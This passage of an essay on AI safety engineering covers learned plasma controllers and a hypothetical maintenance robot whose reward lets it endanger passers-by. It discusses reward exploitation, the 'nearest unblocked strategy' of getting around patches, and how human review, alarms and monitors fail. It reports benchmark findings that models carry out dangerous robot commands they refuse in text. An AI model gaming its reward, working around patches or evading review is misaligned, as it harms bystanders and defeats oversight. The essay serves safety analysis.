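Several of the failures on real machines came from differences between the simulator and the machine. In the TCV holding task, the strict reward cut the boundary error in simulation from 0.35 to 0.18 cm. On the real machine, the controller trained with it had an error of 0.86 cm, compared with 0.70 cm for the controller it was supposed to improve on. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training. Each figure comes from a single plasma pulse, so chance may also have contributed.

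The snowflake controller cut the X-point error on TCV from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. But 0.58 seconds after it took over, the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted.

On DIII-D, an early controller held the plasma's centre in place while the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in training, so the plasma's pressure was higher and it expanded. Subbotin and colleagues changed how the simulator treated pressure and temperature, and later controllers handled changes in heating much better. The vertical position of the X-point was still about 4 cm off in most cases, which they attribute to currents near the plasma's edge that training did not control.

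The HL-3 disruptions are harder to classify. In the first series of experiments, the learned controller ran for 0.1 seconds and then handed the plasma back to the conventional system. Disruptions often followed. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the conventional system, which had difficulty suppressing the voltage variations present at the hand-over. The learned controller's reward covered only the period when it was in control and had no term for how easily another controller could take over. In a second series, the same policy ran three times, for up to 0.4 seconds, without a disruption. By then, the team had a more mature system for controlling vertical position, and the two controllers shared control during the hand-over for 30 milliseconds instead of 10.

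In the EAST simulations, the controller diverted the plasma in nearly all scenarios with a target current below 300 kA but in only 59% of those above it. Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of the failures came from targets the machine could not reach without extra heating. They consider the controller accurate enough for planning experiments but not for running the machine.

These experiments mostly measure the same things as the rewards, so they could miss harm that nobody scored, such as gradual wear in the coils. Tracey and colleagues mention this kind of risk when they discuss training in chunks, writing that large swings in coil current could cause problems that their model does not necessarily capture.

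### How plasma control differs from maintenance

The maintenance robot could harm people in ways that a plasma controller can't. The DIII-D policy produces 18 numbers between −10 and 10, one for each shaping coil, four thousand times a second. It can cause damage only through the coils and the plasma, which physicists have studied for decades. A robot with tools can affect anything within reach, and the danger from the nut extended outside the building.

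Plasma controllers are also trained with short time horizons. Subbotin and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 per millisecond, which makes a reward a tenth of a second away worth less than 0.00003 of an immediate one. The EAST controller's horizon is about ten times as long. Neither controller could learn to take a shortcut whose reward arrives four hours later. However, a short horizon also means that slow consequences hardly count. Adishchev and colleagues point out that the plasma's density takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve, so training has difficulty linking a change in density to the command that caused it.

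Experts also supply the targets. Wu and colleagues took theirs from a successful earlier pulse on HL-3, and Subbotin and colleagues chose reference shapes from past pulses on DIII-D. Rewarding a policy for matching a known plasma gives it little incentive to find a new way of running the machine. The reactor robot's reward requires only a working reactor, regardless of the method used to get one.

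A tokamak has protection that doesn't depend on the learned policy. Some machines can inject a large amount of gas to make a disruption less severe when a separate program predicts one. On TCV and DIII-D, conventional systems started each plasma before the learned controller took over. For a future power plant, Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and activating machine protection whenever the plasma leaves it.

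People still choose the goals, but they can't check each command. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) describes PACMAN, a Princeton framework that combines several machine-learning models and has completed five experiments on a working fusion machine. SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun* reports that PACMAN takes about 20 milliseconds to measure and respond, while an alert human operator needs seconds.

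### Controllers rewarded for performance

A reward for performance is closer to Hobson's example than a reward for matching a shape is. In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jaemin Seo and colleagues rewarded a DIII-D controller for high plasma pressure, as long as the predicted risk of a tearing instability stayed low. In a tearing instability, magnetic surfaces break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and can lead to a disruption. Higher pressure generally means more fusion, so this reward resembles the reactor robot's, with pressure in place of electricity and predicted instability in place of leaked radiation.

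In Wu and colleagues' description, one neural network predicted the risk, and the policy used its predictions to choose the heating power and a target plasma shape. Conventional controllers then adjusted the coils. The system worked on the real machine, but its safety term depends on a learned prediction. If the network underestimates the risk in some high-pressure state, the reward favours entering that state, just as a robot is rewarded for opening the wrong drawer when the model judging its video makes a mistake.

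Performance is also an objective in Google DeepMind's work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), announced in Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025). According to CFS's *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level*, the AI explores many ways of operating the SPARC machine and helps tune its fuel supply, radio-frequency heating and magnet currents to maximize performance while keeping its safety margins. SPARC's performance includes the fusion power it produces.

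Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts of fusion power from CFS and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in CFS.

Much of this work is still preparation. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) still had magnets to install in SPARC when it announced a detailed virtual copy of the machine with Siemens and NVIDIA in January 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Siemens, NVIDIA Will Develop Fusion Digital Twin*. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* that NVIDIA and DeepMind plan to predict SPARC's plasma between pulses, with a virtual copy that learns from every pulse.

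Even if the simulator eventually predicts wear on the vessel wall accurately, the designers will still have to decide how much wear to accept in exchange for more fusion power.

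## Finding the harm in a plan before a robot carries it out

Even if a reward omits something, a person might notice the danger by reading the robot's plan before it starts. In the LessWrong exchange, Hobson's opponent proposed having people and other AI models check every small task this way. To keep the human reviewers alert, another model would slip obviously sabotaged plans into the queue, much as airport security systems insert images of guns into the pictures that screeners inspect.

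Hobson replied that this might catch dangers somebody had already listed, but not those nobody had imagined. The planted plans wouldn't expose that gap, because they only test whether reviewers reject obvious sabotage. A reviewer who rejects all of them may still approve a plan that causes harm through an ordinary step, such as opening a valve.

### What a reviewer can infer from a valve number

To see that "open vacuum valve 6" could injure a passer-by, a reviewer has to know about the loose nut, the straight evacuated line with its breakable cover, and the people outside the window, none of which is in the plan. Engineering drawings would show the line and its cover, but not a nut dropped last week.

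Hobson contrasted finding one sane plan with ruling out every insane one. This slightly overstates a supervisor's work, because the supervisor judges only the plans the robot proposes. Hobson acknowledged that people could read each plan and send back the bad ones, but he doubted that this would save any labour.

Sending plans back also creates a safety risk, because after each rejection the robot proposes its next-best plan, which may be harmful too. Suppose ten harmful plans score higher than the best safe one, and the reviewer catches each harmful plan 95% of the time. The chance of catching all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know that air rushing into a vacuum can throw objects will probably miss every plan that depends on it.

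### Asking the simulator

A simulator that predicts the nut's flight can also display it, so reviewers don't have to work from the text alone. Hobson's point that nobody can watch a whole simulated world applies here too. He also noted, when discussing the use of a video simulator to design a bridge, that each video shows only one possible future. A bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing stays up in nine videos out of ten. In the reactor example, the nut flies in every run but injures someone in only one run out of a hundred, so reviewers would need to watch about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an injury.

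A program can search records that nobody has time to watch. If the simulator stores the position and speed of every object, an engineer can search for loose objects that ever carry more than 1 joule of energy, or for those that end up outside the work area. Both searches find the nut, even though the engineer didn't specify nuts or vacuums. This partly answers Hobson, because one search can cover a class of harms that nobody has listed individually.

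Somebody still has to think of the class of event to search for. A search for fast objects wouldn't find the toxic gas from his solvent example. Broad queries also return harmless events, such as a half-kilogram spanner dropped from waist height, which carries about 5 joules. Comparing the robot's plan with the ordinary procedure would shorten the list to the events that occur only under the robot's plan.

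Such checks already find harms that don't show up in success rates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which tests simulator records against rules that must hold throughout a run. Robot policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

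### An alarm for surprises

Hobson's opponent described a second safeguard for harms that reviewers miss. While the robot works, a simulator predicts the next camera frame, and a program compares the prediction with what the camera records. When the accumulated error exceeds a set threshold, the program calls a human supervisor. The opponent's example was a bolt that starts to dissolve when the simulator predicted it would stay solid.

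One way to measure the error is

surprise = −ln p,

where p is the probability the simulator gave to what then happened. Suppose the simulator gives a 99% chance that the bolt will look the same in the next frame. An unchanged bolt adds 0.01 to the total, while a bolt that has shrunk adds 4.6. With a threshold of 20, the alarm goes off after five frames of shrinking, or half a second at ten frames a second.

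The nut doesn't set it off. If the simulator predicts the nut's flight with 99% confidence, each frame of that flight adds only 0.01 to the total. Even an injury may not set it off. The simulator gave the injury a 1% chance, so a camera outside would add 4.6 to the total, but only once, because the next prediction starts from a frame that already shows the injured person and later frames are no longer surprising.

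A cruder simulator that left out the nut might trigger the alarm, but only after the robot had opened the valve. Accurate prediction doesn't correct the reward, and here it also keeps the alarm from going off. Hobson made the same distinction when he told his opponent that recognising mistakes was a different problem from an AI that knew it was doing damage but didn't care.

The alarm is still useful against unexpected events if the robot does something safe while it waits for a person. Stopping at once is not always safe, as an industrial accident from around 1980 shows.

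### The batch reactor that froze its controls

The account comes from IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter that the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz wrote at ICI in October 1981. The accident happened at another company, which Kletz did not name.

A computer controlled a batch reactor, a vessel that makes a chemical one load at a time. Its program's rule for any fault was to leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it followed the rule.

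By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor. The computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser, so the rule kept the flow low. The operators investigated the low oil level signal and found that it was false. By then, the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve lifted and discharged the contents into the atmosphere.

The software met its written requirement to freeze the controls during a fault. That requirement was a stand-in for keeping the plant safe, and it failed when safety required a control to change. The mismatch is the same kind as in the reactor example, but no learning was involved. The accident depended on unlucky timing, whereas training actively searches for high-scoring behaviour. The accident is therefore good evidence that engineers leave gaps in their requirements, but not of how often a learning robot would exploit them.

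Kletz contrasted this with a fault at one of ICI's own plants. A microprocessor there was supposed to switch off all its outputs if the power failed for more than 20 seconds, but it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. Tests against the written requirement can catch that kind of fault, but the batch reactor's computer would have passed them.

Calling a person does not guarantee a good decision either. In another incident in the newsletter, a power failure caused a computer to print a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately shut the plant down. Instead, he watched the list print and wondered what to do.

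A team had reviewed the batch reactor in advance, using a method like the hazard and operability study described below. But the team didn't understand what the computer would do and treated it as a "black box". Kletz wrote that they should have asked exactly how the computer would respond to every deviation, including a lost or false signal, and what would follow. If the result could be dangerous, they should have considered different instructions and independent back-up systems. Kletz (1995) later discussed in *Computer Control and Human Error* how such studies could reduce errors in computer-controlled plants.

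### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way to search for dangers that nobody has listed. A team writes down what a part of the plant is meant to do, then combines a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "as well as", with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each combination describes a deviation. A student worksheet from the University of Michigan (2021), also about a batch reactor, has columns for each deviation's causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations.

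For valve 6, the intention might be to let air into the vacuum jacket slowly until the pressure inside matches the pressure outside. If the plant has no safeguards on this line yet, part of the worksheet could look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No air flow | The valve sticks | Technicians unbolt a chamber that is still under vacuum | Check the pressure before unbolting |
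| More air flow | The robot opens the valve fully at once | The shock damages thin windows and instruments | Fit a narrower inlet |
| Something as well as air | A loose nut lies beside the opening | The nut flies out of the far end of the line | Fit a mesh and a strong end cover |
| Air flow too early | The robot doesn't wait for the helium pipe to warm up | Air freezes onto the pipe, and the helium boils and builds up pressure | Open the valve only above a set temperature |

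F. K. Crawley led a real HAZOP that produced a close parallel to the nut. It examined a pump that drew in water for fighting fires. When he asked what might enter the intake "as well as fire water", the answer was a diver. The intake therefore got a wide, bell-shaped mouth, which slowed the incoming water to half a metre per second, and bars to catch anything large.

The guide word prompts a question, but someone on the team has to know the answer. Crawley's team knew that divers worked near the intake. A team that has never seen loose parts near a vacuum line might write only "dust" and overlook the parts.

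A HAZOP team also looks for departures from an intended operation, and here the intended operation is the robot's plan. If the team takes rapid opening as the intention, "more flow" means even faster flow than that, and the team may miss the danger in the plan itself. "As well as" still works, because it prompts the team to ask what else could move along with the air.

The time this study takes is a serious obstacle if the robot invents a new procedure for each job. Suppose a plan has 500 steps, and the team checks three quantities against seven guide words at each step. That makes 10,500 deviations. At two minutes each, the study takes 350 hours, while the shortcut under review saves four hours. A plant can reuse a study of valve 6 for later jobs only if the robot still operates the valve in the way the team considered.

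### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that doesn't assume something has to break or deviate to cause harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives examples of accidents in which every component worked as specified. In one, a car-hire company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's movement disabled them all, and they blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

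Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* describes the method's four steps. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and then identify scenarios that lead to losses.

For the fusion plant, the purpose includes a list of losses, such as injury to staff, injury to people outside, a radioactive release, damage to the machine and lost output. This list already helps in designing a reward, because an engineer who compares it with the reactor robot's formula can see that the formula covers only radiation and output. The engineer can list injury to people outside without foreseeing how it might happen.

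The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls each process. Here the robot's policy sends a command to the valve, the valve changes the pressure in the chamber, and gauges and cameras send information back. A human supervisor can approve or stop the policy.

Analysts then look for unsafe commands. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a command can be hazardous, and Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, adds a fixed form for writing each one down. It names the controller, the command and the circumstances, as in "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". For valve 6, the list might include:

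| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Required command missing | The robot does not open valve 6 before technicians unbolt the chamber |
| Unsafe command given | The robot opens valve 6 while a loose object lies in the line and people are beyond its far end |
| Too early or too late | The robot opens valve 6 before the helium pipe has warmed up |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot closes valve 6 while the pressure inside is still below atmospheric |

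The batch reactor's failure belongs in the last row because the computer had begun to increase the cooling water and the freeze rule stopped the increase too soon. The Japanese industry association JASA (2025) recommends filling in this list fairly mechanically, without asking yet whether each entry is realistic. This keeps analysts from dismissing an unlikely-sounding action before looking for a way it could happen.

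The last step is to look for those ways, which *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts into four classes by where the problem lies in the control loop. For valve 6, a camera could fail to show a passer-by, or a faulty motor could open the valve further than the policy commanded. The chamber could also respond badly to a correct command. Or the policy could have accurate information and open the valve anyway, because its reward gives it no reason not to. The reactor example is of the last kind, and the remedy is to change the reward or restrict the valve.

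Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Berger's *STPA Guide* applies it to an autonomous work machine, which suggests that it can at least be used on robots.

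STPA narrows the search for the nut but doesn't guarantee that the analysts will find it. They have to work out what would make opening the valve unsafe, and only someone who knows what a vacuum can do would think of a loose object in the line. Still, starting from an injury outside gives them a reason to ask how a valve could cause one.

### Translating a learned policy into rules

Kletz's advice to ask what the computer will do is harder to follow with a neural network than with an ordinary program. Engineers can read the batch reactor's freeze rule in its code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers. One solution is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network and is readable by people.

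Montana, Jacobs and colleagues tried this with a simulated submarine cooling loop in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (2026). If a submarine's reactor loses a coolant pump, water can still circulate because hot water rises and cold water sinks. The simplified loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor's heat. The submarine's tilt affects the flow, and some angles can make the water too hot.

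The policy switches the heaters on and off. At each step it receives the reward

r = n if T < T_limit, and r = n − c otherwise,

where n is the number of heaters on, T is the temperature and c is a fixed penalty. Once trained, it kept the temperature below the limit at the angles tested and turned off heaters when the team simulated a fault in a heat exchanger.

Montana and colleagues then recorded 6,000 examples of the policy's choices and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, on them. The tree used only the current temperatures of the two legs, while the policy also receives the tilt and earlier temperatures. With up to eleven questions in a row, the tree matched the policy's choice up to 97% of the time.

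One branch of the tree reduces the first leg to a single heater once its temperature passes 337.45 kelvin, about half a degree below the limit of 338. A reviewer can read that rule and decide whether half a degree is a wide enough margin. The reward has no term for a wider margin, so a policy that runs close to the limit receives more reward.

The tree also showed a strange rule that turned on all eight heaters when one leg was hot and the other cold. The loop's physics prevents such large temperature differences, so training never penalised the rule. Montana and colleagues consider it arguably harmless for that reason, but say that finding it lets engineers correct it. The rule could matter if a broken thermometer reported a hot leg as cold, much as a false oil signal started the trouble in the batch reactor.

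Surrogates are less helpful with the nut because they describe the policy's choices, not their consequences. A perfect surrogate of the maintenance robot might give the rule "if the jacket has a fault and the pipe is warm, open valve 6", which is the line the reviewer already had. Surrogates can also easily miss rare choices. If a policy takes some action once in 100,000 decisions, a sample of 6,000 decisions has only about a 6% chance of including it.

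### Whether AI models recognise physical hazards

An AI model might know enough physics and engineering to make an inference that a human reviewer misses. Google DeepMind tests this kind of knowledge with its ASIMOV benchmarks. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced the first version, which compared models' safety judgements with people's.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They based its scenes on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one scene, a three-year-old has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from a list, judge its severity and decide how a proposed action would change the risk. Other tests use short videos or require a model to point at objects that a robot with stated limits can safely handle.

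| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for three large models |
| Recognise whether an injury would be highly severe | 88.7% correct on average for the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct at best |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct at best |
| Point only at objects the robot can safely handle | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

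The three large models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Reviewing a plan depends mainly on judging how an action changes the risk, and the 74% score is less impressive than it looks. In 121 of the 319 written scenes, the action made no difference, so a model that always answered "no difference" would score 38%. Only 41 of the actions increased the risk, so a model could miss many of them and still score well overall. The test also describes the relevant facts and offers a choice of injuries, but an instruction such as "open vacuum valve 6" includes neither.

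All three model families were worse at recognising risks in video than in written scenes. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. Further training can reduce some of these weaknesses. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 examples of physical limits, it broke those limits less often than any of the major models they tested.

These results are from September 2025, and later models have probably improved. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model controlling a robot refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model was better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also reports that the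 model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and restarted it once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping for people nearby also would not help the passer-by, who is never near the robot.

*ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without settling what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Valve 6 is an example, because the danger depends on where one plant's pipe points.

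Newer models still cause harm when they control robots directly. *LEASH* (2026) tested six, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on a benchmark called RoboRisk and found generally high rates of harm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave models dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, seven models overall refused 73% of such requests in text, but only 25% when they wrote programs for a simulated robot and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm's position or joints directly.

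These instructions were harmful from the start, unlike a request to repair a reactor. Still, the gap is some evidence that a separate review step could help, because a model that reads a proposed action as text may object to something it would have done while controlling the arm.

The reviewing model would also need the right information. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that AI agents reliably approved valid actions when they received a complete package of evidence, but succeeded far less often on the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. For valve 6, a complete package would include a drawing of the line, a recent photograph of the opening and a map of where people walk outside. Someone would have to know that reviewing a plan for a valve requires all three.

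## Limits on the robot and agents that question their reward

Engineers can also try to prevent the shot without relying on a reviewer to notice it. They can change the reward, put physical limits on the robot, or build an agent that doesn't take its reward literally.

### Patching the reward

The obvious fix is to penalize projectiles, for example by subtracting 1,000 megawatt-hours from the reward for every nut that leaves through the window. The shortcut would then score 8,400, less than the ordinary procedure's 9,000. But the robot could spend six minutes picking up loose nuts and then open the chamber as quickly as before, which would score 9,390. If there were also a washer beside the opening, it would fly out instead, without incurring the penalty for nuts.

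The designer could widen the penalty after each accident. The figures are again illustrative:

| What the penalty covers | Best remaining plan | Reward | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open the chamber at once | 9,400 | A nut flies out of the window |
| Nuts leaving the building | Pick up the nuts first | 9,390 | A washer flies out |
| Metal objects leaving the building | Pick up all loose metal first | 9,380 | A plastic cap flies out |
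| Any object leaving the building | Close a steel shutter first | 9,375 | The nut bounces around a room where someone may be working |
| Any fast object, indoors or out | Clear away everything loose first | 9,350 | The rush of air damages instruments |

Writers on AI safety call this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. An article of that name on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, describes a system that ranks some plan X highest. If its designers add a penalty P to exclude X, the next-best plan may be X′, the plan most like X that doesn't trigger P.

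*Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that this will keep happening when a system searches for anything that meets its goal, works in a setting too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans, and lacks a complete description of what people value. Such a system can find a similar plan whenever one is blocked. The reactor robot meets all three conditions. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works in almost the same way. Chess is too complicated for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so it doesn't need endless patches.

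The article's main example is an AI that has to make people happy. If its designers forbid it from giving people heroin, it will probably find another drug with much the same effect. In that example the harmful act itself earns the reward, whereas the reactor robot gains nothing from the nut's flight. The robot therefore gives up only a few minutes of output to avoid it, and by the last row of the table flying objects no longer endanger anyone. A penalty that covers the whole physical class of event can therefore end the series, but this took four patches.

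Hobson accepted patching for machines of moderate ability. In *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, he predicted that an AI trained on many engineering examples would fail completely the first ten times, but could become mostly competent if people kept patching it. That may be acceptable if the failures only waste parts, but much less so if each one could injure somebody.

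A robot might also learn a general rule from its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on. The post suggests giving the robot all the patches and having it work out what they have in common. One commenter thought neural networks might do this naturally, because "don't break vases" is a simpler rule than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that the button matters. The post's author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

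In the same discussion, one commenter says that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed strategies for a naval wargame, found a nearby unblocked strategy several times after rule changes.

### Penalties and constraints

With a penalty, the designer has to decide how many megawatt-hours an injury is worth. A constraint instead sets a limit on injuries, and the robot looks for the highest reward within it:

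maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Here E means the average over many runs, R is the reward, C is a cost such as the number of people injured in a job, and d is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

Suppose the limit d is one injury in 10,000 jobs. The dangerous procedure injures someone in one job in 100, so a robot that always used it would break the limit, even if the procedure saved eight hours instead of four. With a penalty, the designer would have to double the amount per injury from 40,000 to 80,000 megawatt-hours to offset the extra time saved.

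But the limit applies to the average, so the robot can still use the dangerous procedure occasionally. If it uses it in one job out of 100, it causes an average of one injury per 10,000 jobs, which is exactly the limit, and its average reward rises from 9,000 to 9,004. The designer can prevent this by applying the limit to each procedure separately. A limit of zero would also prevent it, but would probably rule out all maintenance, because every procedure carries some risk.

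A constraint doesn't completely remove the exchange rate between injuries and energy. The designer chooses the limit d, and the training program finds the penalty that enforces it. A common method raises the penalty for C while the average of C is above d and lowers it while the average is below. In this example, the penalty settles near 40,000 megawatt-hours per injury, the level at which the two procedures score the same.

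To be 95% sure that a procedure stays within this limit, engineers need about 30,000 simulated runs without an injury.

More importantly, someone still has to name the hazard. If C counts only leaked radiation, C is zero for both procedures, and the dangerous one is chosen for its higher reward of 9,400. For this reason, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* treats a constraint and a change to the reward as two kinds of patch. A constraint on injuries covers all the flying objects in the earlier table if the simulator includes the people they might hit.

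### Fences, speed limits and interlocks

*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends limiting an AI to kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden plans. Factories already do something similar by fencing in robots, which limits where an arm can do damage, whatever program or policy controls it.

The main international standard for industrial robot safety is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, including mechanical stops and software limits on its movement. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the finished installation, or robot cell, and includes requirements for fences, monitored speed limits, emergency stops and interlocks that prevent a restart. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot",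 because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole installation, including whether the arm is fitted with a soft gripper or a knife.

A wire fence would keep people away from the robot's arm, but it would stop the nut only if it stood in the nut's path and had holes smaller than the nut. A solid screen is better. Hobson's opponent suggested keeping people out of the robots' work areas with shields of Lexan, a brand of the tough plastic polycarbonate. The nut carries only about 10 joules, so a reasonably thick sheet would probably stop it. The screen would also stop the washer and the plastic cap, even if no one had listed them.

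Hobson replied that people would have to build and install all those shields. His opponent had claimed that robots could reduce labour a thousandfold, which would leave people only 0.1% of the original work. Suppose a shield takes 100 hours to build and serves 1,000 jobs that each used to take technicians 10 hours. Building the shield then takes 1% of the original labour, which rules out a thousandfold saving but still allows a very large one. Hobson's objection is therefore strongest for work that needs a new shield each time.

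Limits on the arm's speed and force wouldn't help against the nut. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the standard's pressure limits matter most for contact with sharp edges, and its force limits for contact over a large area, such as the side of the arm. These limits protect people the robot touches, and might also stop it from levering a bolt against a vacuum chamber with a crowbar. But a robot can open a valve slowly and gently, and the atmosphere supplies the energy. Air entering an empty chamber of 100 cubic metres can do about 10 million joules of work, while turning the valve's handle may take only a few joules.

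An interlock on the valve could limit that energy directly by keeping the wide opening locked until the pressure inside the chamber is within 1% of the pressure outside. The remaining pressure difference could accelerate the nut to at most 13 metres per second, with about a tenth of a joule of energy. The robot would have to wait for the chamber to fill through the narrow inlet, so the shortcut would save almost no time.

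The interlock works without any list of nuts, windows or passers-by, but an engineer has to recognise that an empty chamber is dangerous. Engineers also have to limit the robot's tools and reach so that it can't get around the interlock, because its reward still rises by nearly 400 if it unscrews the lock or cuts into the chamber somewhere else.

Hobson's opponent proposed a similar limit on purchasing. Instead of ordering parts itself, the main AI would pass requests to a separate, tested system, some of it written by people. This would make it harder for an AI to buy computer chips for a purpose nobody intended, but it would not affect parts already in the building, such as a nut. Hobson pointed out that human engineers regularly order custom components, so a strict purchasing system would also block some useful work.

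### Making stored energy safe before work starts

Maintenance has its own rules, because technicians often have to remove the guards that protect them during normal operation. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to control dangerous energy before anyone works on a machine. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* sets out the steps in order:

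1. The worker learns what kinds of energy the machine contains, how much, and how to control them.
2. The worker shuts the machine down.
3. The worker isolates it from every energy source, for example by closing a valve in a supply line.
4. The worker puts a lock or warning tag on each isolating device.
5. The worker releases, disconnects or restrains any energy still stored in the machine.
6. The worker checks that the machine is isolated and free of energy.

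Push buttons and control circuits don't count as isolating devices, so a software instruction to leave valve 6 closed would not meet the rule, but a locked valve would. The lock has to be strong enough that nobody can remove it without excessive force or unusual techniques, such as bolt cutters. Cutting may be a normal technique for a maintenance robot that carries cutting tools, so a lock that meets this requirement might not stop it.

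The fifth step matters most for the nut. OSHAcademy, a safety training company, gives the example of venting pressurised fluids until they reach atmospheric pressure. An empty chamber needs the reverse, with air flowing in until the pressures match. A technician who let the air in slowly, checked the gauge and only then unbolted the chamber would not launch the nut.

But the robot's shortcut also removes the pressure difference, in about two minutes, and anyone who checked the gauge afterwards would find nothing wrong. A reward term for reaching atmospheric pressure before unbolting would therefore not prevent the shot. OSHA also requires the employer to make the stored energy safe, and a person would understand that a blast of air through an open line doesn't meet that requirement. For the robot, engineers would have to build the plant so that air can only flow slowly, for instance with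 a narrow inlet that the robot can't widen.

The rule also requires workers to inspect the area and make sure that nonessential items are gone before they take off the locks at the end of a job. If somebody dropped the nut during an earlier repair, workers might have found and removed it during the inspection at the end of that repair.

| Limit | Would it stop the nut? | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
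| Wire fence around the robot | Only if the mesh is fine enough and in the right place | Floor space, and delays when people need to enter |
| Solid screen in front of the window | Probably, for people outside | Time to build it, and harder access |
| Speed and force limits on the arm | No | Slower work, and less ability to free stuck parts |
| Interlock that waits for equal pressure | Yes, if the robot can't get around it | Nearly all of the four hours the shortcut saves |
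| Lockout with slow filling | Yes, if the robot can't speed up the filling | The same hours, plus a worker's time |

These rules do not fully cover a fusion plant. OSHA's rule is meant to protect employees, not passers-by. It also excludes power-generating installations under the exclusive control of electric utilities. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* lists a separate standard for electric power generation. ISO 10218 covers workplaces that exclude the public, and it leaves out the hazards of nuclear environments, ionising radiation and robots on mobile platforms. An engineer can still use its methods, but complying with it would not show that the reactor robot is safe.

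A new Machinery Regulation replaces the European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. An annex in the European edition of ISO's robot standard, *Robotics* (2025), matches the standard's clauses to the older directive. It links the directive's requirement for isolating energy sources to the clause on hazardous energy, and marks radiation and the hazards of mobile machinery as "not covered".

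### Treating the written reward as evidence

Physical limits restrict what the robot can do without changing what it gains from the shortcut. Another approach is to build a robot that treats its reward as incomplete evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward should produce good behaviour in those situations, but it may mean very little in others.

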